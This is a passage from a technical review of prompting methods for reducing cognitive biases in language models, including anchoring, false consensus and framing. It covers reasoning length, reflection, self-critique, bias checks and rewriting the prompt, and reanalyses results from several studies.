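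The method could reduce bias because an anchor should have little effect on the answer to a general question. "How does one forecast next Sunday's temperature?" has the same answer whether a stranger has predicted 60°F or 76°F. But this protects the final estimate only if the principle leaves little room for judgment, as with the ideal gas law, which allows only one answer. When a principle allows many answers, as in forecasting the weather or valuing a car, the anchor can still influence which one the model picks.

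Zheng and colleagues found evidence of the same weakness when they analysed errors. More than 90% of the errors that PaLM-2L still made on physics questions arose while it was applying the principle. A number in the prompt also has the most opportunity to interfere at this step.

A user can instead write the principles into the prompt, which stops the cue from influencing the choice of principle. They resemble the criteria stated in many instructions to ignore a cue, but they describe how to reach an answer as well as what to judge. The user has to know enough to write them, and any mistake in them will affect every answer.

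### One anchoring question, step by step

The Ottawa temperature question from *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* shows how this works. The prompt gives last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a staff member's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. The model's reasoning below is an invented example.

In the abstraction step, the model writes that a forecaster should start from the latest comparable reading and move part of the way towards the normal temperature for the time of year. In the reasoning step, it recalls a normal temperature of 74°F, moves halfway from 68°F and answers 71°F. If it does exactly this with both predictions, the anchoring index is 0. The anchor can return at several points:

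| What the anchor changes | Answer with 60°F | Answer with 76°F | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0 | 71.0 | 0 |
| How far the model moves towards normal: a fifth or four fifths of the way | 69.2 | 72.8 | 0.23 |
| The normal temperature it recalls: 70°F or 78°F | 69.0 | 73.0 | 0.25 |
| The principle, which now says to average its own estimate with any available forecast | 65.5 | 73.5 | 0.50 |

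In the second and third rows, the model follows the same principle with both anchors, and a reader who saw only one answer would find nothing wrong with it. In the last row, the principle is ordinary forecasting advice, but it builds the anchor into the answer. Supplying a principle with fixed weights and named inputs would close most of these gaps, but the user would then have done much of the forecasting.

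The actual models did worse than any row of the table. When the prompt asked for principles first, the answers to this question differed by 14.8°F on GPT-4o and 15.5°F on GPT-4, out of a possible 16. Their principles either permitted using the prediction or failed to rule it out. The two-phase prompt tested on SynAnchors told the model to set criteria independent of any reference value. It worked better on some questions, perhaps because this instruction ruled out the principle in the table's last row.

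### An early test on false consensus

The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as you do. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested whether reasoning reduces this effect in four models available in early 2024. Each model played 40 student characters and read four short stories, including one where a supermarket wants to use the student's filmed remarks in an advertisement and one where voters decide on funding for space exploration.

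The researchers presented one of two options as the model's choice and asked the model what percentage of its peers would choose each. The score is the difference, in percentage points, between the estimates for an option when that option was presented as the model's choice and when the other was. They compared four prompts, asking for a direct answer, an answer with reasoning, reasoning before the answer (chain of thought), or reasoning that the model then rethought before answering (reflection).

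| Model and story | Direct | With reasoning | Chain of thought | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, advertisement | 8.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4, space | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, advertisement | 25.2 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, space | 9.1 | 20.3 | 15.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, advertisement | 1.0 | −0.9 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, space | 17.8 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
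| Mixtral 8x7B, space | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect, and in some of their results it did. Chain of thought almost eliminated it for GPT-4 on the space story but made no difference for the same model on the advertisement. Reflection nearly removed it for Claude 3 Opus but tripled it for GPT-4 on the advertisement. The 40 characters differed only in name, gender and nationality, so the test items are really the four stories, which are too few to establish which prompt is best.

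GPT-4's results on the space story suggest that it matters whether the reasoning comes before the answer. Asking for an estimate with reasoning left the score at 20.0, while requiring the reasoning first lowered it to 0.3. Reasons written after an answer can't affect it, so a prompt to "answer and explain" may produce the explanation too late to change the answer.

In a separate comparison, the researchers inserted ready-made reasoning of similar length and asked for a direct answer. Irrelevant reasoning raised GPT-4's score on the advertisement from 8.3 to 19.5 and Llama 2's from 1.0 to 37.0. Reasoning against the assigned choice lowered GPT-4's score to −9.5 and Claude's from 25.5 to −29.5, reversing the effect instead of removing it. These results count against the idea from Huang, Bie and colleagues that other content simply dilutes a cue, because the content of the added text mattered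 more than its presence.

The right score may be a small positive difference rather than zero, because a person's own choice is some evidence, though weak, of what similar people would choose.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before each answer, even without a chain-of-thought prompt. Many also let users limit the length of that reasoning, so researchers can test the dual-process prediction directly by keeping the questions fixed and varying the amount of reasoning.

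In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan compared models' answers with and without reasoning. The study used seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, and 30 short management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Kraishan ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3's reasoning version, so Kraishan compared them with their sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and sampled every version of each scenario ten times.

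The average magnitude of the bias scores was higher in the reasoning models than in the comparison models, by 0.056 for GPT-5.1, 0.026 for DeepSeek, 0.015 for Qwen and about 0.03 for Claude. The pooled difference of +0.031 was not significant (p = .157), with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The comparison models' scores averaged roughly 0.25, so even the low end of that interval would be a reduction of only about 4%.

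Bias also did not reliably fall as models used more reasoning. Kraishan measured the tokens each model actually produced. Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens under the three limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under all of them, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. A study that relied on the requested limits would have treated GPT-5.1's nearly identical amounts of reasoning as different.

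No model's bias declined significantly as its reasoning got longer. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly, mostly between no reasoning and a little reasoning. The results don't cover reasoning much longer than 3,400 tokens.

The six biases behaved very differently. A positive score means that the cue moved answers in the direction typical of people:

| Bias | What it means in people | Average score | 95% interval |
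|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number seen beforehand | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Equivalent wordings lead to different choices | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing decision they made earlier | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
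| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

After correction for multiple tests, only anchoring and framing differed reliably from zero. Anchoring was positive in all seven models, from +0.11 for Qwen3's reasoning version to +0.20 for Claude without reasoning. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were negative in all seven. The amount of reasoning had no reliable effect on any of the six biases.

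Loss aversion complicates the pooled comparison. Kraishan notes that the negative loss-aversion score is what someone who simply maximised expected value would get on these items. If so, a model that reasoned better about them could receive a *higher* bias score, and loss aversion and framing together make up more than half of the average magnitude. The pooled result is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning leaves answers dependent on these cues than that it fails to improve decisions. This objection doesn't apply to anchoring, but the anchoring evidence comes from only five scenarios.

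### Restating the numbers

Kraishan tested a much shorter intervention, an instruction to restate every number before answering. It reduced anchoring by between 0.004 and 0.036 on the five scenarios, and the average reduction of 0.015 is about 9% of the original effect. On a scale with 11 options, the anchor moved answers by about 1.6 options, and restating the numbers reduced that shift by 0.15 of an option.

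The p-value of .057 reflects the small number of scenarios more than the effect of the instruction. With only five scenarios, a two-sided sign test, which counts how many moved in the right direction, can't give a p-value below .0625, even when all five improve. The effect varied by model, and DeepSeek-V3 became more anchored.

Kraishan contrasts the instruction with additional reasoning, which did not reduce anchoring. The contrast is suggestive at best, because the study didn't test the two against each other and a benefit as small as 0.015 could easily be missed in the reasoning results. Restating may help by putting the relevant figures next to the anchor just before the model answers. It adds one line to the prompt and little to the output, so it is easy to try, but it is unlikely to remove much of the bias.

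### Why other studies found weaker anchoring in reasoning models

Some earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell an item to another in 322 simulated negotiations per condition. In the anchoring condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In another condition, they also told the buyer that the seller was using this tactic.

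The buyer's utility is 1 if it pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest price it should accept. The bias is the drop in utility when the seller uses the tactic. GPT-4o sold to GPT-4o and to o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Qwen2.5 sold to Qwen2.5 and to QwQ, a reasoning model that Qwen developed from it.

| Buyer | Utility without the tactic | Utility with the tactic | Drop | Drop when the buyer knew |
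|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Without the warning, this holds only for QwQ, and o1 lost as much utility as GPT-4o. One unit of utility equals 70% of the gap between the two sides' target prices, so for an apartment that the seller wanted to let for $2,550 and the buyer wanted to rent for $1,530, o1's drop would cost about $286 and QwQ's about $186. Both reasoning models paid less than their counterparts in every condition, including the one without the anchoring tactic, so they negotiated better even where they were no more resistant to the anchor.

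The warning reduced the drop for every buyer, and by far more for o1 than for GPT-4o. Perhaps reasoning helps a model act on a warning by letting it work out a counteroffer instead of just trying to discount the opening price. But the researchers didn't warn buyers whose sellers weren't instructed to anchor. A warned buyer may bargain harder whatever the opening price, which would look like resistance to anchoring.

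Some of the disagreement with Kraishan comes from which models were compared. QwQ and Qwen2.5 are related, but QwQ's additional training may have changed more than its use of reasoning. SynAnchors, which found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were anchored less often than GPT-4o, isolates reasoning even less well, because these models come from different developers and differ in size and training data. Kraishan's comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 isolate it better because the weights stay the same.

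How bias is measured matters most for framing. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. According to Kraishan's account of that study, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable advantage on the other biases. If a test checks only for the human pattern, a model whose answers move the opposite way counts as resistant. Kraishan's score counts that movement as bias, so the same behaviour can be rated differently in the two studies.

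The tasks also differ. In the negotiations, the prompt gave the buyer a target price, and in one example o1 kept bargaining towards it after a high opening offer. Reasoning could lead the model to return to that target at every turn. Many of the SynAnchors questions offered no such alternative to the anchor, because the researchers chose quantities the models were unlikely to know. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when the prompt or the model's knowledge supplies another number to reason from. Repeating the negotiations with buyers who have no target price would test this.

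## Asking the model to review and revise its answer

A model that reasons before it answers often just justifies the answer it already favoured. Reflection adds a check for bias, either during the reasoning or afterwards. Early results on numerical estimates were poor. The reflection prompt in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* left most of the anchoring in place, and SynAnchors' request to rethink the answer increased the share of anchored questions. Results have been better in tests where the model chooses between answers, but some of the reported gains are larger than the bias they were meant to remove.

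### What a review has to get right

Reflection comes in several forms, which users can combine:

- A standing instruction, usually in the system prompt, tells the model to check itself for bias while it reasons. This takes a single call.
- A second turn shows the model its first answer and asks for a revised one.
- A check for a named bias defines one bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and asks whether it influenced the decision.

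Like a bias warning, each of these methods works only if the model detects the bias, identifies which way it pushed the answer, and corrects by the right amount. Unlike with a blinded copy, the cue is still in the context window during the review, so it can influence the critique as it influenced the answer. In a second turn, the first answer is also in the context and may act as another cue.

The size of the correction matters less when the model picks between two options, because the correction only has to be large enough to change the choice. What counts then is how many wrong answers the review fixes and how many right ones it spoils:

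accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × f − a × b

The same review prompt can help a weak judge and harm a strong one, because the strong judge has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. If a review fixes 25% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a judge that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 67%, but a judge that starts at 95% falls to 91.5%.

### A standing instruction to check for bias

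*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a standing instruction that told the model to check whether it was biased and, if so, to adjust its reasoning. The instruction named no particular bias. The paper tested it on five models from 2024 and early 2025. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relative R1-70B, reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 do not.

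The researchers compared asking the model to review its answer with two other methods: a system prompt that warned about four biases, and sets of five worked examples in the prompt, each showing a biasing cue and the correct answer. They tested all three on ten-option chemistry questions and on Truthy-DPO, a set of paired responses in which one is labelled as better. The cue in these tests was a false statement that most people, or an authority, supported a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

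| Test | No cue | Cue | Cue, with reflection | Cue, with targeted prompt | Cue, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, majority opinion | 50 | 50 | 58 | 48 | 54 |
| Chemistry, authority | 55 | 39 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| Preference pairs, majority opinion | 64 | 47 | 57 | 66 | 74 |
| Preference pairs, authority | 65 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 78 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reflection works better on factual questions, while targeted prompts and examples work better on preferences. The accuracies with the cue fit that conclusion, but their meaning changes when they are compared with the first column.

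On chemistry questions that included a majority opinion, asking the models to reflect raised accuracy by 8 points, although the cue hadn't lowered it on average. Four of the five models ended up more accurate than they were without any cue, so most of this gain can't come from removing bias. The instruction may have made the models work through the chemistry more carefully, but the study didn't test it without the cue. Some of the gain may also be noise, since average accuracy on chemistry without a cue ranged from 47% to 55% across the study's four experiments.

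The authority cue gives better evidence that reflection works. The cue lowered the average chemistry score by 16 points, and reflection brought it back to where it started. But recovery varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 regained 14 of the 31 points it had lost, while R1-70B gained 22 points after losing only 2.

On preference pairs, the examples raised accuracy well above its level without a cue. But as in Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues' test of warnings, the endorsed response in each pair was always the wrong one, so a model could score well just by rejecting it.

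Each method also made some models worse. With the authority cue on preference pairs, reflection lowered accuracy by 6 points for GPT-4o and 5 for DeepSeek-V3. With the majority cue in chemistry, the targeted prompt lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 12 points. The examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points there but raised Llama 3.3's by 38, to 81%. Llama 3.3's accuracy without any cue was 35%, so debiasing can't account for that jump.

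Reflection did not reduce position bias. Without it, average accuracy on preference pairs was 70% when the better response came first and 74% when it came second. With reflection, the gap widened, to 69% and 78%. In chemistry, the accuracy gap between correct answers placed first and last grew from 8 points to 10.

A fourth test attached an irrelevant sentence to one of the responses. Llama 3.3 was right on 45% of preference pairs when the sentence was attached to the better response and on 73% when it was attached to the worse one. Reflection left these figures almost unchanged, at 42% and 72%. With worked examples they became 59% and 58%, close to the 62% that Llama scored without the irrelevant sentence. The drop from 73% to 58% could be a good sign, since Llama had been getting some pairs right only because the sentence made the worse response less attractive.

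Wang and colleagues also report that reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models, but their chemistry results don't support this. On average, reasoning and non-reasoning models both gained about 8 points with the majority cue and about 16 with the authority cue.

### Cues that look like reflection

Text that resembles reflection can itself influence a model's choice. When the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses, DeepSeek models shifted towards the later one. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by an overlapping team, examined such cues in 17 models, ten of them reasoning models. The study was first published in July 2025 and now includes GPT-5.

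The reflection prompt in this study was again a standing instruction, telling the model to ask itself whether superficial features were influencing it, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether it had considered all the relevant information. On chemistry questions, now cut down to two options, the prompt raised the reasoning models' average accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on the cue. The other models' accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The cues had lowered the reasoning models' chemistry accuracy by only about 5 points on average, so part of the largest gain probably reflects better chemistry rather than less bias.

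In the study's test on preference pairs, reasoning models lost 8 points on average when the phrase "However, on the second thought" stood between the responses, but the whole loss came from OpenAI's o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine models showed no change on average. The better response always came first, so a model that always chose the first response would have scored 100%. The drop may reflect a switch from favouring the first position to favouring the second, which would be weak evidence on whether reflection improves judgment.

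GPT-5's results were mixed too. In chemistry, reflection raised its accuracy from 83% to 98% with the "wait" cue but lowered it from 94% to 87% with "let me think". On preference pairs, it gained 1 to 5 points.

The study also added fabricated arguments for the wrong answer after both options. Reflection changed the group averages by between −3 and +5 points when these arguments were present. In the published examples, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ repeated phrases from the fabricated arguments in their reasoning. This suggests that a review can fail when the model has copied a flawed argument into its reasoning, because nothing there clearly marks the argument as having come from the prompt.

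### Checking for a named bias, and declining to answer

A more specific check may make a bias easier to detect. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues present the BRU dataset, 205 multiple-choice questions they wrote, each designed to trigger one of eight biases. One question asks whether seven-letter words ending in "-ing" are more common than seven-letter words whose sixth letter is "n". They can't be, because every word in the first group is also in the second.

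The general check asked the model to define cognitive bias and identify any instances in its decision-making. The specific check did the same for the bias that the question was designed to trigger. Both are prompting, and the researchers tried them on GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have long since replaced. When the models had to choose an answer, accuracy was as follows:

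| Model | No check | General check | Specific check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.2% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 44.4% | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.4% | 43.9% | 50.2% |

These improvements are very large, but the test favours the checks. Every question contained a trap, so the results don't measure how often a check would lead a model to abandon a sound answer after wrongly detecting bias. Naming the bias is also a strong hint, particularly for textbook puzzles. And both checks had the model write out a definition and an analysis, which might have helped on its own.

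A user who doesn't know which bias to name could ask a model to find it. GPT-4o identified the intended bias in 65% of the questions and gave a synonym or a broader category in another 15%. The prompt stated that each question contained a trap, which made the task easier than noticing a bias unprompted.

Zhong and colleagues then let the models abstain by choosing an extra option, "I am not sure". With the specific check, GPT-4's accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 93.5%. The counts behind that figure, recalculated from the published percentages, are less impressive:

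| GPT-4 | Right, must answer | Wrong, must answer | Right, may abstain | Wrong, may abstain | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 137 | 74 | 79 | 52 |
| General check | 140 | 65 | 62 | 22 | 121 |
| Specific check | 162 | 43 | 115 | 8 | 82 |

With the specific check, letting GPT-4 abstain removed 35 wrong answers but also 47 right ones. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 79% to 56%. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 57% of the questions it skipped.

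Whether letting the model abstain is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention scores 0. The model scores 162 − 43c when it has to answer and 115 − 8c when it may abstain, so abstention is better when c is above 47 ÷ 35, or about 1.3. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.1 for Gemini and 0.65 for Llama 3, whose forced answers were often wrong. A doctor who can order another test may accept fewer correct answers in exchange for fewer errors, but someone who needs an answer to every question would not. The higher accuracy on answered questions mainly reflects which questions the model chose to answer, so it isn't evidence that the model judged them better.

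### A judge that criticises its own verdict

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a separate review on newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120B and Gemma 4 26B. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model chooses between the candidate answers without explaining its choice.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, its verdict and a definition of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias influenced the verdict, and is to say so only if the evidence is clear.
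3. The model reads this critique and decides again.

The researchers compared this self-critique with a bias warning given before the first verdict, and with a critique from RBD-8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect biased judgments. Only the RBD-8B method involves training. Each of the seven tests had 500 items. The table gives the average over the three judges, recalculated from their individual results. The figures are percentage accuracy, except for position, where they show how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

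| Bias towards | Original prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| First position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Positive tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Cited authorities | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Polished formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |

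Self-critique improved on the original prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, the exception being gpt-oss-120B on position bias. The trained critic made all three judges less consistent on position bias, although its training had covered that bias. It also lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations involving authority, confidence and formatting, which its training had not covered.

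These results are the strongest in favour of reflection, but they measure accuracy only with the cue present. The original prompt already told the judge to avoid bias, so a general reminder can't explain the difference, but extra reasoning might. For example, the test for longer answers used mathematics problems, where a step-by-step critique could catch an arithmetic error whatever the length of the answer.

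Self-critique was less effective than the warning against authority bias. To test for this bias, the researchers added fabricated citations to the wrong answers and made the right ones sound casual. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of these items wrong. Self-critique fixed 28 and made no correct verdicts wrong, while the warning fixed 62 and, judging by the final accuracy, made about three correct verdicts wrong.

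According to Yin and colleagues, the critique typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet still labelled the verdict unbiased. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The critique noted that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that the judge had picked the answer citing it because that answer was more relevant to the question. A reviewer that is asked whether a verdict is biased can miss a mistake that it would catch if asked whether the verdict is correct.

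The warning's advantage may be smaller in practice, because real citations are often good evidence and the same warning could lead a judge to discount them too much.

The researchers also gave Claude a generic critique prompt, which asked about "any systematic bias" without naming one. Averaged over the seven biases, it gained 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for a prompt that named the bias, although the researchers describe it as nearly as effective. The generic prompt did at least as well on position and tone, but it gained only 0.8 points on longer answers, compared with 4.6 for the specific prompt. It is still a reasonable choice for a user who doesn't know which bias to look for.

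A model asked to review its own verdict might defend it. Yin and colleagues tested this by telling Claude that the verdict came from a different model. The results changed by no more than 0.8 points on any bias, so a tendency to defend its own answers does not seem to be what limits the method.

### Worked examples compared with revision

The final comparison concerns social bias, but it gives the clearest picture of overcorrection. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, turned five techniques for reducing prejudice in people into three-step procedures for models. One is to recognise a stereotype, imagine a person who contradicts it, and describe that person in detail. The researchers applied the procedures in different ways:

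- In the worked-example condition, the prompt contained the procedure and one example of its use, and the model then answered.
- In the revision condition, the model answered first. It then received its answer and the procedure, and revised the answer.
- In the training condition, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of the procedures, plus 100 general ones.

CrowS-Pairs, one of their five bias benchmarks, measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences. The ideal score is 50%. These results are for revision without a worked example:

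| Model | Original | Worked example | Revision | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 | 20.9 | 45.8 | 64.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1 | 25.0 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 63.5 | 22.4 | 47.7 | 63.3 | 45.3 |

With one worked example, the models overcorrected and ended up further from the 50% target than they started. The example showed the direction of the correction but not its size. Revision brought all three models within about 4 points of the target, while fine-tuning alone hardly moved them. The improvement therefore comes from prompting. On this benchmark, adding fine-tuning to revision helped only the smallest model.

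The paper's figures conflict on whether the procedure works without the example. For Llama 3.1 8B, one table shows a CrowS-Pairs score of 49.7%, close to the ideal 50%, while another shows a slight increase in bias.

Revision also did well on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to jobs by stereotype. It cut the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences by more than half in every model, while the worked example left it unchanged. Revision caused one clear loss, on questions whose text already gave the answer, where Llama 3.3 70B's bias score rose from 0.4 to 2.4 (0 is ideal).

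In free writing, which method looks better depends on the measure. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B continue sentences about people from different groups and counted how many continuations were negative. Giving the model the procedure in advance, without an example, lowered the negative share from 10.7% to 5.6%, while revision barely changed it, at 10.3%. But this share measures tone, not differences between groups. Averaged over the two kinds of sentence tested, the gap between paired groups fell from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points with revision and rose to 5.4 with the procedure in advance. The paper gives no margin of error for these gaps, so they are only weak evidence that revision reduced bias.

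Revision roughly doubled the response time, because the model had to answer twice.

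## Rewriting the question or withholding the biasing information

When a model reviews its own answer, the biasing cue is still in its context window. Removing the cue from the input avoids this problem. The model can rewrite the prompt without the cue before answering, or the user can leave the cue out. Either method can work far better than an instruction, provided it removes the whole cue and keeps all the information needed to answer.

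### Self-help

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, introduced a method they call self-help. The model first rewrites the prompt so that a reviewer "would not be biased by cognitive bias", and then answers the new version. They tested it on BiasBuster, their set of 13,465 prompts about student admissions, against three alternatives:

- a warning, "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias"
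- one worked example of a biased or unbiased decision
- a pair of examples, one biased and one unbiased

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all long since superseded. In the framing test, the prompt ended with either "Will you admit this student?" or "Will you reject this student?" The table gives the percentage of students admitted.

| Prompt | GPT-4, "admit?" | GPT-4, "reject?" | GPT-3.5, "admit?" | GPT-3.5, "reject?" |
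|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5 | 78.0 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Warning | 36.0 | 83.0 | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| One example | 42.5 | 83.5 | 44.5 | 35.0 |
| Pair of examples | 37.0 | 94.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| Self-help | 27.0 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 |

Self-help cut GPT-4's gap between the two versions of the question from 40.5 points to 1, while the other methods left the gap about as large or widened it. In a published example, GPT-4 replaced "Will you admit this student?" with "What is your decision for this applicant?" If it rewrites the other version the same way, the two prompts become almost identical. On GPT-3.5, self-help left a larger gap than either the warning or the pair of examples.

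In another test, Llama 2 7B had to judge whether a student was good at maths, and only the student's gender varied. It answered yes for 26% of women and 58% of men with the same records. Self-help reduced this gap to less than half a percentage point, but the model then answered yes for fewer than 8% of either group. With a single example, the gap disappeared because the model answered yes for every student.

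GPT-3.5's gender gap widened from 8.5 to 15 points under self-help, and the model removed the gender cue from only about 9% of the prompts. GPT-4 removed the cue from every prompt, but its original gap was only 2 points, so there was little bias to reduce.

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that more capable models are better at rewriting. This fits the gender results, but the type of cue also mattered. Llama 2 13B removed the framing cue from every prompt, while the generally stronger GPT-3.5 kept it in 17% of them.

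### Checking the prompt sentence by sentence

Self-help rewrites the prompt in one pass, without first identifying what is wrong with it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, argue that this is not enough when a prompt contains several cues. Their method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, repeats three steps:

1. Determination. The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each could cause a bias. If none could, the loop ends and the model answers the prompt.
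2. Analysis. The model names the biases and explains why the sentences could cause them.
3. Debiasing. The model uses this analysis to rewrite the prompt, keeping the task itself, and returns to the first step.

One of their prompts asks whether a statement about the economy describes an expansionary or a contractionary phenomenon. The statement warns that large trade deficits could eventually force changes in prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The correct answer is "contractionary", but the prompt contains three cues that favour "expansionary". The model is told that 70% of the questions have the answer "expansionary", that only a wrong answer of "contractionary" will be severely punished, and that most people think the answer is "expansionary".

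Self-help removed the 70% figure and told the model to answer "without fear of punishment", but it kept the majority's opinion. The model answered "expansionary".

The loop ended with a prompt containing only the request and the statement, and the model answered correctly. Lyu and colleagues print only the first and last prompts, but the process might have gone like this:

1. The first check flags the 70% figure and the punishments but misses the majority's opinion.
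2. The analysis identifies availability bias and loss aversion.
3. The rewrite deletes those sentences.
4. The second check flags the majority's opinion, which is now the only cue left.
5. The analysis identifies the bandwagon effect, and the rewrite deletes the sentence.
6. The third check finds nothing, so the model answers.

If each step takes one call, this process needs eight calls, compared with two for self-help.

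The full test used biomedical research questions, legal questions and statements about monetary policy. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over these three tasks, recalculated from the individual results. The rows for one cue also average over the three kinds of cue.

| Model | Cues | Original prompt | Warning | Self-help | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One | 55.9 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 83.9 |
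| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Several | 8.3 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | One | 60.8 | 70.6 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | Several | 9.3 | 27.7 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One | 55.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Several | 41.0 | 57.5 | 70.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One | 67.6 | 66.9 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Several | 27.2 | 44.9 | 81.3 | 88.9 |

With one cue, the loop's extra calls improved GPT-4o's results only slightly over self-help. They helped more with several cues, and they helped the weaker models in both cases.

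Lyu and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on GPT-3.5. Without the check, the model analysed and rewrote the prompt only once, and accuracy fell from 78% to 48% on prompts with several cues but only from 84% to 80% on prompts with one. Without the analysis, accuracy on prompts with one cue fell to 69%. Repeating the loop therefore seems to catch cues that the first pass missed, and naming the bias in the analysis seems to improve each rewrite.

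The study doesn't report accuracy for the same questions without cues, so it can't show whether the loop restored the models' normal performance. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate after the loop when the original prompt contained several cues than when it contained one. If the loop always recovered the same clean question, we would expect similar accuracy in both cases. Perhaps the model recognised the more heavily biased prompts more easily and cleaned them more thoroughly.

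### Missed cues and deleted evidence

A rewrite can fail by leaving in a biasing cue, as self-help did with the majority's opinion, or by removing information the model needs. Missing information is harder to notice because the new prompt looks unbiased.

If being wrong brings a severe penalty for only one of two answers, an unsure person has good reason to choose the other. GPT-4o was right on only 4% of the biomedical questions with this punishment cue, but it may have been responding to the stated incentives rather than misjudging the evidence. Deleting the sentence about penalties makes sense if the user wants the most probable answer, but if the penalties are real, deleting it changes the decision the user has to make.

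One of GPT-4's rewrites for BiasBuster has a similar problem. In the original prompt, a professor is choosing among four students, one of whom is already a summer intern in the lab. The rewrite leaves out the internship, which Echterhoff and colleagues treat as a cue for status quo bias. Their prompt doesn't include how the internship went, but a real professor would know how the student had performed, and that could be the best evidence available. In another example, GPT-4 removed a student's gender but also the fact that the student came from Myanmar.

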